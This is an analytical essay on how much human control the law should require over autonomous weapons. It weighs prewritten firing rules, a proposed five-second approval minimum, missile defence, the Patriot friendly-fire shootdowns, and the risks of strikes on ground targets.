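Gopalaswamy and Dant treat prewritten rules as a form of human control because people choose and test the conditions for firing in advance. A stricter position would require a person to approve every lethal engagement. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim of Senator Mark Kelly's amendment as keeping humans in authority over lethal force, which sounds close to the stricter position. But someone who writes a rule and answers for its results can also claim "ultimate human responsibility". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

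ARI proposes a legal minimum in between, which would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon could carry out a lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Five seconds is probably too little for many military decisions, because an officer has to rely on symbols that may be wrong, while a driver sees the road directly.

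Rules written in advance work best for intercepting missiles. A missile has no crew, its speed and exhaust are distinctive, and engineers can test the rule against recorded launches. The main dangers are an unannounced space launch, perhaps with astronauts aboard, and an enemy who uses decoys to use up the interceptors. A strict requirement to approve each shot would not apply if "lethal" means killing people. If it did apply, it would be impossible to meet in a large attack. One approval for each salvo would be a reasonable compromise when there is time. According to the table above, there would be time for ARI's five seconds against a single missile, but Golden Dome could probably claim the exemption.

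**Shooting down a crewed aircraft.** Automated air defence has a worse record here. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado less than ten seconds after detecting it. The Army then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire without a deliberate human step. Later an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. According to ARI, that order automatically started an engagement, and Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft. The officer had either never known this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure.

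A rule written in advance could prevent some of these deaths. If the system may fire automatically only at objects flying faster than 1,000 metres per second, it will spare ordinary crewed aircraft, though not a returning space capsule. But it also won't fire automatically at cruise missiles and drones, which fly at aircraft speeds and are the targets crews most easily confuse with aircraft. A person should approve each shot at those targets wherever the distance leaves enough time. Over the United States it often does, since an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes more than 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. The crew of Gettysburg approved its shots, so approval is a safeguard only if the person approving can get information that the display lacks, such as by radio or from a fighter sent to look.

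ARI's proposal is weakest in this case. Its main historical evidence is the Patriot shootdowns, but Patriot is a time-critical defence, so the exemption would probably cover it. ARI also writes that the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless when a crew has ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five. A law could protect aircrews better by exempting only shots at objects that cannot have people aboard. The directive does not draw this line clearly either, because it limits its own exemption to "materiel targets" but leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate dictionary.

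Rules written in advance are least reliable against ground targets. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank the drones then find, or whether the drones have begun choosing targets themselves.

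In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but argues that they cannot replace human judgement in close combat. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots were aimed at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that software able to point out contradictions might have prevented this human error. The article's better argument is that no rule written beforehand can list every clue that would help a soldier judge intent. A child crouching beside a road, for example, may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos also claims that more data and computing power will not close this gap, but that is a prediction, and many predictions about what AI could never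 do have already failed.

Requiring a person to approve each strike has little drawback when the target is a building or a parked launcher, because it will usually still be there a few minutes later. The person has to check the target, however, and five seconds would not have been enough to find the school at Minab in a recent photograph. ARI acknowledges that time alone does not guarantee judgement. It also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before buying them, with a document for each listing its unsuitable uses. For ground targets, a legal minimum would be more useful if it specified what evidence must be checked instead of how many seconds the check must take. It could require an image less than a day old and a search of the list of protected sites, with a record of who looked at them.
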